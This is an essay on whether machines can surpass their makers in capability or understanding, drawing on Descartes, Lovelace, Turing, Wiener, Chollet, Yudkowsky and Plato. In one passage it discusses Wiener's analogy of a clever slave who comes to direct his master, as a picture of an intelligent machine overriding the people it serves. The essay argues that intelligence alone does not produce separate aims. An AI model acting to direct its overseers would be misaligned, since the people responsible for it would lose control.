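# Whether Machines Can Exceed Their Makers, and What the Limits of Knowledge Imply for Building Artificial Minds

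## What "greater than its maker" can mean

Whether a made thing can be greater than its maker is an old question in philosophy and theology, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made it a practical one too. Nobody disputes that most machines can exceed their makers in some respect. A crane, for example, can lift more than its builders could together. But a machine that outthinks its builders strikes many people as close to a contradiction, as though the builders would have to pass on something they never had.

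The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, traces that reaction to what he calls the trickle-down theory of creation. This view prevailed before Darwin and held that ants, pebbles and people all come from a creator more exalted than any of them. In 1868 a critic named MacKenzie complained that Darwin's theory reversed this picture by implying that one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett agrees that the theory implies this and thinks it is true. But evolution is an odd maker, and a person does not exceed it in the way that a crane exceeds an engineer. We need to clarify both "greater" and "maker" before we can answer the question.

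### Capability and understanding

Capability is how well a system performs a stated task, whatever goes on inside it. Understanding is being able to explain why something works, predict what would change it, and apply that knowledge to new cases. A crane can lift more than its engineer, but only the engineer can explain why a longer arm would tip it over.

Mental work, too, can be done without understanding. Before electronic computers, Dennett recounts, "computers" were people, many of them women with mathematics degrees, who understood arithmetic. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing saw that this understanding was unnecessary. A machine that follows simple rules for reading and writing symbols can do the same sums without error and without any grasp of number. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension, but he does not think the line between the two is fixed. He argues that as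 competence grows, it becomes less and less persuasive to insist that no comprehension is present. Living things build their other abilities out of parts that comprehend nothing, and he sees no reason for comprehension to be an exception. This argument puts the burden of proof on those who see an unbridgeable gap, but it gives no rule for how much competence amounts to how much understanding.

Understanding is also the harder of the two to measure, even in people. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) arranged 90 participants in Gothenburg in chains of five. Each participant had five attempts at placing weights on a wheel's four spokes to make it roll faster down a one-metre track, then passed two of these designs and a short written theory to the next person in the chain. By the fourth person, the wheels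 came close to the highest speed physically possible, as they had in two earlier versions of the experiment in Lille and Lyon.

The three laboratories disagree about whether participants understood more as the wheels got faster. The Lille team concluded that designs improve through copying and small changes, without anyone needing to understand cause and effect. The Lyon team gave much of the credit to individual reasoning about physical objects. In Gothenburg, two measures of understanding produced conflicting results for the same people. Their scores on a test of predicting which of two wheels would roll faster were unrelated to the speed of the wheels they built, but the quality of their written theories rose with speed. Högberg and colleagues blame the test, since participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them. Understanding is hard to measure even when five people build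 a wheel, so a claim that a machine understands more than its maker needs to specify the test that would show it.

### Four kinds of maker

The maker may be one person, a team, a civilisation, or a process without aims, such as evolution. For each of these, we can ask whether a machine could exceed it in capability and whether it could exceed it in understanding, which makes eight separate questions.

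| Maker | Can the product exceed it in capability? | Can the product exceed it in understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Yes: a crane lifts more than its builder | Not the crane, which can explain nothing |
| A team | Yes: a chess program can beat everyone who worked on it | Not a program that only plays, since any of its programmers can explain the rules to a beginner |
| A civilisation | Yes, if people may use only the tools of some fixed date; no, if they may use the machine itself | Unsettled: the machine would have to explain what no field of science can |
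| A blind process | Yes, at some tasks: people can move a firefly's genes into tobacco | Yes, and easily, because the process understands nothing |

The "yes" in the last row establishes little. The larva of the caddis fly builds a food sieve that resembles a lobster trap, and for similar reasons. People have thought through the reasons for the trap's design and written them into patent applications, but Dennett points out that the reasons for the sieve's design exist nowhere in the larva's brain or in natural selection. Anyone who understands the sieve therefore understands more than natural selection, their ultimate maker. This refutes the claim that no maker can produce something with more understanding than it has, but it does not show that makers who already understand a great deal can do the same.

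The row for civilisations needs more care because a civilisation is usually the true maker, even when one inventor gets the credit. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) gives the example of the bicycle. The earliest riders pushed along the ground with their feet. Pedals fixed to the front wheel added leverage, and manufacturers then made that wheel ever larger for speed, until the machines became dangerously unstable. The chain drive then separated speed from wheel size. At each stage, builders could refine a design only up to a limit, and they had to use another physical effect to get past it. No single builder contributed all of these steps, so a bicycle that is faster than its builder owes much of that advantage to earlier builders.

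A civilisation also keeps advancing as its machines improve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence as performance beyond that of large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. In principle, though, those experts could match any superintelligence by building one and using it. The report therefore limits them to the technology of an arbitrary year, 2010. To qualify, a machine must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology.

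### How people make today's models

Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software carries out, but developers train current AI models, in stages described in the background chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. They choose and clean an enormous collection of text, images or other data. They also write a training procedure that runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. A language model is usually trained to predict the next piece of a text. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for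 good outputs, such as answers that people prefer or solutions that a program can check. The finished model contains billions of weights, all set by training rather than written by a person.

Such a model has several makers. A team wrote the procedure, a civilisation wrote most of the text, and the adjustment of the weights resembles evolution because it keeps what works without recording why. An engineer who speaks no Portuguese can help to train a model that translates Portuguese well. It is unremarkable that the model exceeds the engineer, because its Portuguese came from the people whose writing went into the data. It would be more surprising if the model translated better than all of them. The engineers' position also raises a question like those Socrates put to the experts of Athens: can people make a mind when they cannot say what a mind is?

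### Outdoing people and designing a better machine

A machine can exceed people without being able to design a machine better than itself, and the reverse is also possible. A chess program can defeat every living player but be unable to design anything. A modest program that tries out changes to its own settings may find a better version of itself, though people still outperform both versions.

The two ideas became entangled through a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing, which the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so he reasoned that the machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

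Good's argument rests mostly on his definition, because a machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at design. But Good compares the machine with any single person, and no single person would have built it. If a large team had needed decades of inherited science to produce the first ultraintelligent machine, a machine somewhat better than each member might still be a worse designer than the whole team. The argument therefore needs a further premise, and Genewein and colleagues supply a plausible one: developers can copy a digital system exactly, along with everything it has learned, run many copies at once, and pool their experience, so a single machine could become a team. Improvement could then, in theory, become faster than exponential, but Genewein and colleagues add that frictions in finite systems usually slow such growth into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody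 knows at what point this would happen for AI research.

Self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself, lies between the two cases. The later version beats the earlier one without a person showing it how, but people wrote the procedure that turns game results into changes in the program. Logicians use formal systems to make exact claims about what a machine can establish, including what it can prove about a successor. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which theorems follow mechanically.

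### Why "greater" is not one scale

Much writing about AI assumes a ladder, with narrow programs at the bottom, human-level machines in the middle and superintelligence at the top. The middle rung is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001. People who use the term still disagree about which people the machine has to match. Genewein and colleagues take the median person, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. The same study found that the profiles behind these scores were "jagged", strong on knowledge and very weak on storing long-term memories, which a single position on a ladder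 does not show.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally reasonable formula would give a very different number. They argue that the human standard does not help, because it reflects what one species happens to do well. People learn languages easily, for example, but reason badly about abstract propositions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities and a poor reference point for generality.

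Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar" intelligence and that of AI "strange". A strange intelligence combines abilities far above the human level with failures that few people would ever commit, sometimes within the same subject. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a model with superhuman coding ability that repeatedly proposed invalid chess positions. It had already loaded software that could have checked them but did not use it. Whether the same system outperforms human experts can also depend on the time allowed for a task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison, using agents that are now old, in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

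A serious mathematical reply to all this is the score that Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed, which ranks every possible agent on a single scale. The score of an agent π is the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where V is the reward that the agent can expect to earn in the environment and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more. However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, so changing the language changes the weights and can change which of two agents scores higher. The choice that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call arbitrary therefore remains, as a choice of language. Genewein and colleagues use the score as the theoretical backing for their definitions, but they do not apply it literally, and they accept that actual systems may have jagged profiles.

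The better evidence for a single scale is statistical. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found one that explains 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten tests. On this measure, language models look more uniform than people, which seems to contradict the idea of strange intelligence.

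It does not, because the two findings concern different comparisons. A common factor means that a model that beats others on one test tends to beat them on the rest. It does not measure how far each score is above or below the human level. If every model wrote good code and none could fold a shirt, the written tests would still yield a strong common factor. Some of the widest gaps are in physical tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2026 figure of 12% for robots' success rate on real household tasks. Krakauer also points out that newer models beat older ones at nearly everything and that laboratories train with the well-known tests in mind, both of which strengthen the factor. The factor may be weakening. On a set of four tests, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models specialised in step-by-step reasoning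 arrived. The 64% figure comes from only four models, too few to confirm the change.

A single success or failure is weak evidence about whether a machine has surpassed its makers. Critics of image-recognition programs point out that a change to a picture too small for people to see can make the program name the wrong object. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They also warn enthusiasts against inferring wider abilities from a machine's high IQ score. The two may go together in people, but that correlation was found in one species and may not hold in a machine. These arguments are sound as far as they go, but blunders across many kinds of task, unlike a single blind spot, are evidence of low general ability on any reasonable weighting.

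Failures also differ in their causes. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a network trained on a task with two known steps, where the second step depends on sums computed in the first. The paper found that an observer can read the sums from inside a network even when the network doesn't compute them exactly. A network can also compute the sums without passing them on to its final answer, and further training can destroy them. From outside, all of these failures look like the same wrong answer. Whether the network "knows" the sums therefore has no single answer, and the same must be true of much larger systems, whose intermediate steps researchers seldom know.

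Burnell and colleagues propose a practical way to compare machines with people without ranking them on a single scale. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take several tests of each faculty, all using private questions. The resulting profile gives the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. A system above the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but not a team or a civilisation. The method deliberately measures what a system accomplishes, not how. Private questions can show whether the system carries a skill over to new cases, which is one part of understanding. A different kind of test is needed to show whether it can also explain why its answers are right and predict what would make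 them wrong.

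## The principle that a cause cannot produce more than it contains

There would be little point in testing whether a machine understands more than its makers if makers could never pass on more than they have. Many people have thought that they cannot, and their reasoning comes down to a short argument:

1. A cause must have at least as much of any perfection as its effect has.
2. Intelligence is a perfection, and things can have more or less of it.
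3. People are the whole cause of the machines they build.
4. Therefore, no machine that people build can be more intelligent than people.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. René Descartes gave the best-known defence of the first premise while trying to prove that God exists.

### Descartes and the flies

In the Third Meditation (1641), Descartes held that the total cause of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself, because otherwise part of the effect would have come from nothing. Nothing can produce a stone, for example, unless it contains everything in the stone either "formally" or "eminently". A cause has a quality formally if it simply has that quality, and eminently if it has it only in some higher form. Jonathan Bennett, who translated the work for Early Modern Texts, shows why Descartes needed the second term. A thing that makes something else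 rigid need not be rigid itself, and God, who in Descartes's view causes everything, is presumably not square or muddy.

Descartes applied the rule to ideas as well as to objects. He argued that his idea of an infinite and perfect being needed a cause with as much reality as the idea represented, and that a finite creature like himself could not be that cause. In reply to his first critic, he gave the example of someone who has the idea of a machine with every imaginable intricacy. He said the idea must have come originally from a cause in which all that intricacy really existed. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he allowed that this cause might be the inventor's own ingenuity rather than another machine.

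A second set of critics, led by the friar and mathematician Marin Mersenne, offered a counterexample, which Early Modern Texts gives in full. They argued that flies, other animals and plants come from sun, rain and earth, none of which is alive. They considered life nobler than mere matter, so the effect had something its cause lacked. The example was natural at the time because many people believed that insects grew out of mud and rotting meat.

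Descartes told Mersenne that animals have no reason, so they have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack. If they do have something more, he said, it came from somewhere else, and sun, rain and earth are not their full cause. He thought it irrational to doubt the principle just because part of a fly's cause was unknown.

This reply makes the principle impossible to refute, but it also means that the principle rules nothing out. Whatever anyone observes, a defender can say that the effect is not really superior or that the known cause is not really complete. Suppose a machine proves theorems that its programmers could not prove. A defender could say that the machine has no real intelligence, or that its full cause includes the mathematicians whose work it learned from. The machine would still prove theorems in either case. Mersenne's example of the flies was wrong, since Francesco Redi showed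 in 1668 that maggots do not appear on meat that flies cannot reach. Two centuries later, Darwin supplied a better example.

### What the principle would have to mean for ability

Descartes's scale of reality has three levels. Qualities such as shape have the least reality, finite things have more, and an infinite being has the most. A chess champion, a beginner and a computer are all finite, so they rank equally on this scale. Understood this way, the principle does not rule out people building a machine that outthinks them.

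The conclusion about machines follows only if "reality" means ability at a task, so that nobody can make a thing that does a task better than they do. Cranes are counterexamples to that version, as are pocket calculators, even for mental tasks. A defender could reply that the engineers contain the calculator's speed "eminently", in a higher form, as knowledge of how to build it. That describes engineering fairly, but it doesn't limit how capable a machine can be, because people who multiply slowly can know how to build something that multiplies quickly. Nothing in the principle shows that reasoning is different. The principle is then reduced to the rule that every ability has a sufficient cause, which nobody who builds machines needs to deny.

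The third premise is also doubtful, and Descartes's text suggests why. He considered whether several partial causes might each have given him the idea of one of God's perfections. He rejected this because he held that God's perfections form an indivisible unity, and that separate causes could not have given him the idea of that unity. A machine need not have such unity. One person can contribute the arithmetic, another the chip and a third the medical knowledge, and the result may combine abilities that no single contributor has. So even a reader who accepts the principle can expect a machine to exceed each of its makers, though not all of them combined.

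### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Descartes argued separately, in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), that a machine could never use language as people do, and that everything it did would follow from the arrangement of its parts. *Descartes and the objection of objections* treats these as a single point: people adapt, whereas a machine learns nothing "beyond what it could be programmed to do". Two centuries later, Ada Lovelace said something similar about an actual design.

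In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. The Engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She meant that it would begin nothing on its own, though its output could still be complex. She suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could first express the relations of harmony in a form it could work on. An essay in The American Scholar defends the same view of modern computers, holding that they cannot think but are valuable because they preserve people's thoughts in a form that can run.

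Lovelace's phrase "know how to order" may mean knowing a procedure that leads to a result, or knowing the result itself. A programmer must know the procedure, at least in the kind of programming Lovelace had in mind. But few people would run a calculation if they already knew the answer, so her remark is false of most useful programs on the second reading.

Turing answered Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machine she knew, and that her description did not rule out a machine that could think for itself. He also considered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be sure a person does either, since a person's original work may have grown out of what they were taught or come from following well-known general principles.

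He then turned to the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise, and answered that machines surprised him constantly. He often calculated carelessly or guessed that two voltages would be equal, and the machine's behavior then proved him wrong. This reply is weak on its own, because a kettle that boils over also surprises a careless cook, and nobody credits the kettle with originality. Turing expected the objection that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes the same creative act.

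His better reply was that the objection wrongly assumes that whoever grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once, a mistake he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to make. Checkers (draughts) shows why the assumption is false. Its rules fit on a page, and people played the game for centuries before a team of computer scientists announced in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The rules had always implied this result, but no player knew it. People can therefore write the rules without already knowing whatever the machine will find. The example does not show that the machine chose to look, however, and choosing was part of what Lovelace meant by originating.

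### Wiener and Samuel on ability and will

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

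Wiener's main example was an IBM program that, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the man who wrote it at checkers. The program gave numerical weights to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, and chose the move with the best total. It also reviewed earlier games to find the weights that best matched the winning games. Wiener admitted that the list of factors was rigid, but he saw originality in the program's tactics and even in the weights, which no programmer had chosen.

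Arthur Samuel, who wrote the program, disagreed in *Science* that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and he repeats the claim Wiener had attacked, that a machine puts out only what someone has put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He says a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules. IBM was keen to reassure the public on this point. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page on which the company's experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over.

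Samuel can hardly have meant that a programmer must put in all the skill that comes out, since he had reported a year earlier that his program could learn to play better than he did. He often expected more of machines than Wiener did. In comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) pointed out that Wiener had not expected machines to take over translation, the typing of speech or the work of file clerks and librarians soon. Samuel thought that computers would enter many of the fields Wiener had excluded, because they were a million times faster than the brain and their parts were shrinking rapidly. He still endorsed Wiener's 1952 conclusion that a machine's dangers come from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will.

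Much of what Wiener feared in 1960 does not require machines to have wills either, so Samuel's denial that they have them does not answer it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. The only intention involved is the owner's, but he stated it badly and the machine acted faster than he could discover the mistake. Wiener granted that people can in principle eventually understand every machine they make, but he worried that their criticism might come too late to prevent the damage.

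The two men disagreed about will in one place. Wiener compared the intelligent machine to a Greek slave who was cleverer than his Roman master and must often have ended up directing him. He concluded that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together. But the slave had wishes of his own before the Roman bought him. The comparison shows how an intelligent servant with separate aims might prevail, but it gives no reason to think that intelligence alone produces separate aims.

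Samuel's own argument also had a gap. He said that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. He left out a third position, that people are mechanical and still have wills. Nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that shape their first desires. If intentions that come from an earlier source by fixed rules do not count as one's own, then people have no intentions of their own, and if they do count, a machine might have some too.

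### Evolution as a counterexample

The evolution of those genes contradicts the first premise of the argument from principle, because natural selection has no understanding but produced people, who understand a good deal.

A defender can try Descartes's reply again and say that selection was not the full cause. The full cause would also include sunlight, chemistry, the laws of physics and about four billion years of ancestors, but none of these understood anything until brains appeared. To save the principle, the defender has to add a mind behind the whole process. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, describes this option in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. It is the trickle-down theory of creation, which he finds among mystics as well as advocates of intelligent design. Kelly remarks that it will not help anyone program an artificial intelligence. Moreover,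 the main evidence for such a mind is the principle in dispute.

Kelly calls the other option "up-creation", the making of something that exceeds its maker. He admits the word explains little. Biologists can describe how it happens, through mutation, selection and inheritance, but he thinks they cannot say why the universe allows the greater to come from the smaller. This is less mysterious than he suggests. If some variants do better than others and pass on their advantage, improvements will accumulate, and nothing in the process has to contain the final design beforehand.

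Evolution is a limited precedent for engineers, though, because it took billions of years and was not directed at making a mind. But human makers have an advantage over it, because they can reach designs such as steel frames and wheels by thinking about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, points out that natural selection never gave an animal steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small useful changes leads there.

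### Programming a search instead of the answers

In a blog post of 2 November 2008, "Building Something Smarter", Yudkowsky explained how a deliberate maker can also produce something more capable than himself. If a programmer writes down a good chess move for every position he can think of, the program will play exactly as well as he does, because it only repeats his moves. To get a better player, he has to write a program that searches for good moves. It lists the legal moves, works out the replies to each and the replies to those, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score against strong opposition. The programmer supplies the rules, the scoring method and the order of steps, but the program finds the move, and he may not recognise it as a good one when he sees it.

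The programmer gives up the ability to predict exactly what the program will do, since anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as it does, but can still predict that its moves will tend to win. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Building Something Smarter*, a later discussion page for the post, concludes that this is "not paradoxical."

For chess this is plainly right, and it completes Turing's reply to Lovelace by showing how an ignorant programmer can get results he could not have worked out himself. But the method needs a standard of success that the programmer can write down, such as checkmate. Nobody has an equally exact test for a wise policy or a deep explanation, and a search with a poor test will find things that merely score well, as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory. Yudkowsky's post resolves the paradox of building a better chess player than oneself, but building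 a better thinker in general would require either a test of good thinking or some way to learn one.

### Whether a maker needs a minimum of intelligence

Kelly accepts that up-creation, in which a lesser thing makes a greater one, happens, and asks whether people are capable of it. A frog has some intelligence, but no frog could invent a program to guide a frog-like head towards flies. A chimpanzee probably could not build a mind either. Kelly infers that a mind must reach a certain threshold before it can create a superior one, and says that people assume "with much hubris and without any proof" that they have reached it. In Kelly's view, people mistake being able to imagine a greater mind for being able to build one.

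Turing had raised a related possibility in 1950. In a small pile of uranium, a stray neutron sets off a few reactions that soon die away, but above a critical size the reactions multiply. He suggested that most human minds are below the critical size, so that an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in return, while a few minds turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him definitely below the critical size. He asked whether anyone could make a machine above it, and did not claim to know.

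The frog example is a good reason to think that deliberate designers need some minimum ability. But evolution produced minds without any intelligence, so that minimum cannot apply to every maker. A designer who uses search or selection needs only enough intelligence to set up the process and judge its results. That is more than a frog has, but it may be much less than it takes to design a mind part by part. People have set up such processes successfully for particular skills, and Kelly's assessment of the evidence is now out of date. He called the evidence for up-creation by people "negative and bleak" and explained away even the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, partly by saying that Kasparov was rattled. He is still right that success at some skills does not prove that people could create every possible kind of mind.

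### Chollet's case for civilisation as the inventor

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, raised a different objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He accepted that a made thing could surpass its makers, and he expected superhuman AI to arrive eventually. But he thought civilisation would create it, because no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own. Billions of brains have done the inventing over thousands of years, with the help of books, computers and mathematics. A superhuman machine would be one more member of that civilisation, and working alone it could not build something greater than itself, just as a person cannot. Progress would therefore continue at civilisation's pace, without the explosion that Good imagined.

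Chollet supported this by observing that people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world or solve most of its great problems, and that a gifted child born ten thousand years ago would have had little to work with. He also observed that when one part of a system improves quickly, other parts become bottlenecks. Finally, he appealed to the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about averages over all possible problems.

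Yudkowsky replied that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he helped found. He thought that Chollet's conclusion depended on a general rule that if civilisation puts great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further on its own. Deep Blue had already broken that rule in chess, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go only by self-play, broke it again in three days. Yudkowsky wrote that if building AI is an exception, someone has to say how it differs from winning at chess.

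Yudkowsky also objected to taking human beings as the measure of what a single mind can do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket, but that is no evidence that humans cannot reach the Moon. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, so the modest effect of human genius is weak evidence about a machine with such advantages. Human brains also combine poorly. Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky blamed the slowness of speech, a limit that would hamper a machine's internal parts much less.

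These replies refute the general rule, and the chimpanzee example refutes any argument that would also have ruled out human intelligence. They are weaker evidence that a machine could improve AI on its own. Deep Blue won at chess but could not have designed its successor. Games also have fixed rules, a clear winner and practice that requires only computing time. AI research may need large experiments that take time and chips however clever the researcher is. That would be the kind of special case Yudkowsky asked for.

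Yudkowsky accepted that faster thinking would not speed up AI research proportionally. He guessed that progress might be fifty times faster if researchers could think a thousand times faster but had only ordinary access to computers, and at most five times faster if they had the same brains but processors a thousand times faster. These figures are intuitions, but they make the disagreement clearer than talk of explosions does. Chollet held that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, while Yudkowsky thought they were the main one. Both expected people to build machines more capable than any person, but they disagreed about how much a single such machine could add to what the rest of civilisation was already doing.

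## Socratic ignorance and building a mind without understanding minds

Chollet and Yudkowsky both assumed that people can build a thinking machine. Many people doubt this because nobody knows what intelligence is, and it seems impossible to build something without knowing what it is. Plato wrote about both ignorance and what makers need to know in the fourth century BC, in dialogues whose main speaker is his teacher Socrates.

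### Socrates and the experts of Athens

The *Apology* is Plato's version of the speech Socrates gave at his trial in 399 BC. In Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation (*Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1*), Socrates recalls that his friend Chaerephon asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess answered that no one was. This puzzled Socrates, who did not think he was wise at all, so he tried to prove the oracle wrong by finding someone wiser.

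Socrates began with a politician who had a reputation for wisdom and believed he deserved it. After talking to him, Socrates decided that neither of them knew anything "fine and good", but that the politician thought he did. Socrates was wiser "in just this little thing", that he did not think he knew what he did not know.

In Plato, Socrates says he was conscious of knowing "practically nothing", and elsewhere he claims to know a few things, such as that it is wrong to do injustice. Knowing "practically nothing" is a weaker claim than the popular summary, "I know that I know nothing", which contradicts itself and appears nowhere in Plato. *Socratic Ignorance, Intellectual Humility and Intellectual Autonomy* defines Socratic ignorance as the explicit acknowledgment of a lack of knowledge. Someone can acknowledge one gap while knowing a great deal about other things, like a chemist who admits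 not knowing why a catalyst works.

Socrates next asked the poets what their most carefully written poems meant, and found that almost anyone present could explain the poems better than the poets could. He concluded that poets compose by natural gift and inspiration, as prophets do, rather than by wisdom. He still says that such people say many fine things, so the *Apology* describes makers who produce good work that they cannot explain.

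The craftsmen did know their trades, and Socrates admitted they were wiser than he was in that respect. But each thought his skill also made him wise about "the other most important matters". Socrates asked himself whether he would rather have both their knowledge and their folly or neither, and preferred to stay as he was.

AI developers have something in common with both groups. They can explain their training procedures in detail, as a craftsman can explain his trade, but they cannot fully explain how the finished models work. Their skill at training models doesn't make them experts on what minds are or on how their products will change society.

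### How to look for something unknown

In Plato's *Meno*, a young aristocrat named Meno tries several times to say what virtue is and fails. Socrates says he does not know either and suggests they look for the answer together. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he knows nothing at all about it, and how he would know it was the thing he was looking for if he happened to find it (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924).

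Gail Fine restates the problem as a dilemma in 3:16 AM's *All you wanted to know about Plato on Meno's paradox*. Inquiry is a systematic attempt to gain knowledge one lacks. People either know what a thing is and have nothing to look for, or don't know what it is and cannot look for it. David Ebrey, in *The Meno*, separates the difficulty of starting an inquiry from that of finishing one, since even someone who finds the right answer by luck has to recognise it.

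Plato's answer is that learning is recollection. Socrates says he has heard from priests and priestesses that the soul is immortal and has already learned everything in earlier lives, so inquiry is only remembering. To demonstrate this, he asks one of Meno's slaves how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The slave first suggests sides of four feet, which would give sixteen square feet instead of eight, and then three feet, which would give nine. After more questions, he sees that the side he needs is the diagonal of the original square.

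Ebrey points out that Socrates never clearly explains how recollection makes inquiry possible. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says he cannot confidently assert most of what he has just argued. He will fight only for the claim that people become "better and braver and less helpless" if they believe they ought to look for what they do not know. This is a good reason to inquire, but it does not show that anyone will succeed.

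The slave's example suggests a simpler answer that does not require an immortal soul. He did not know how long the side was, but he knew that the square had to have an area of eight square feet, which was enough to reject his guesses of four feet and three. People can look for something they cannot describe if they have a test it must pass. Turing proposed such a test for machines in 1950, suggesting that a machine should count as thinking if a questioner could not reliably tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Anyone who rejects that test can choose others, such as writing software or diagnosing patients. Meno's problem is more serious for understanding than for capability, because understanding is harder to test.

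### Acting on true opinion

Near the end of Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that he and Meno were wrong to assume that only knowledge can guide action well. Someone who knows the road to Larisa can lead others there, but so can someone who has never been there and has a correct opinion about which road to take. Socrates concludes that true opinion is "as good a guide to rightness of action as knowledge".

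Meno then wonders why anyone should value knowledge more highly than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works would run away unless tied down. True opinions are useful as long as they stay, but they tend to escape until people tie them down with "causal reasoning", which turns them into knowledge. On Ebrey's reading, a person who always acted on correct opinions would always succeed, but is very unlikely to keep acting on correct opinions without an account of the cause.

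The history of scurvy shows that a remedy can work without a theory, and that the lack of a theory may matter only when someone changes the remedy. The Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice to its sailors in 1795, and the disease almost disappeared from its ships. Nobody knew about vitamin C, and many doctors credited the acid in the juice. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which are just as sour but contain much less of the vitamin. Few people noticed the difference at first because steamships had shortened most voyages, but scurvy returned on polar expeditions.

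Plato also draws a conclusion that does not apply to machines. He has Socrates say that statesmen such as Themistocles governed well by true opinion rather than knowledge, and so could not make other people like themselves. But a developer can copy a trained model exactly, which passes on its abilities, however little anyone knows about how it works.

### Deutsch's demand for a theory of explanation

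The modern argument from ignorance depends on the premise that nobody can make a thing without understanding how it works, though its supporters often leave this unstated. Even with that premise, the argument shows only that people cannot build a mind yet. Ignorance can end, so anyone who claims that people will never build one has to show that this ignorance is permanent or that some other obstacle would remain without it.

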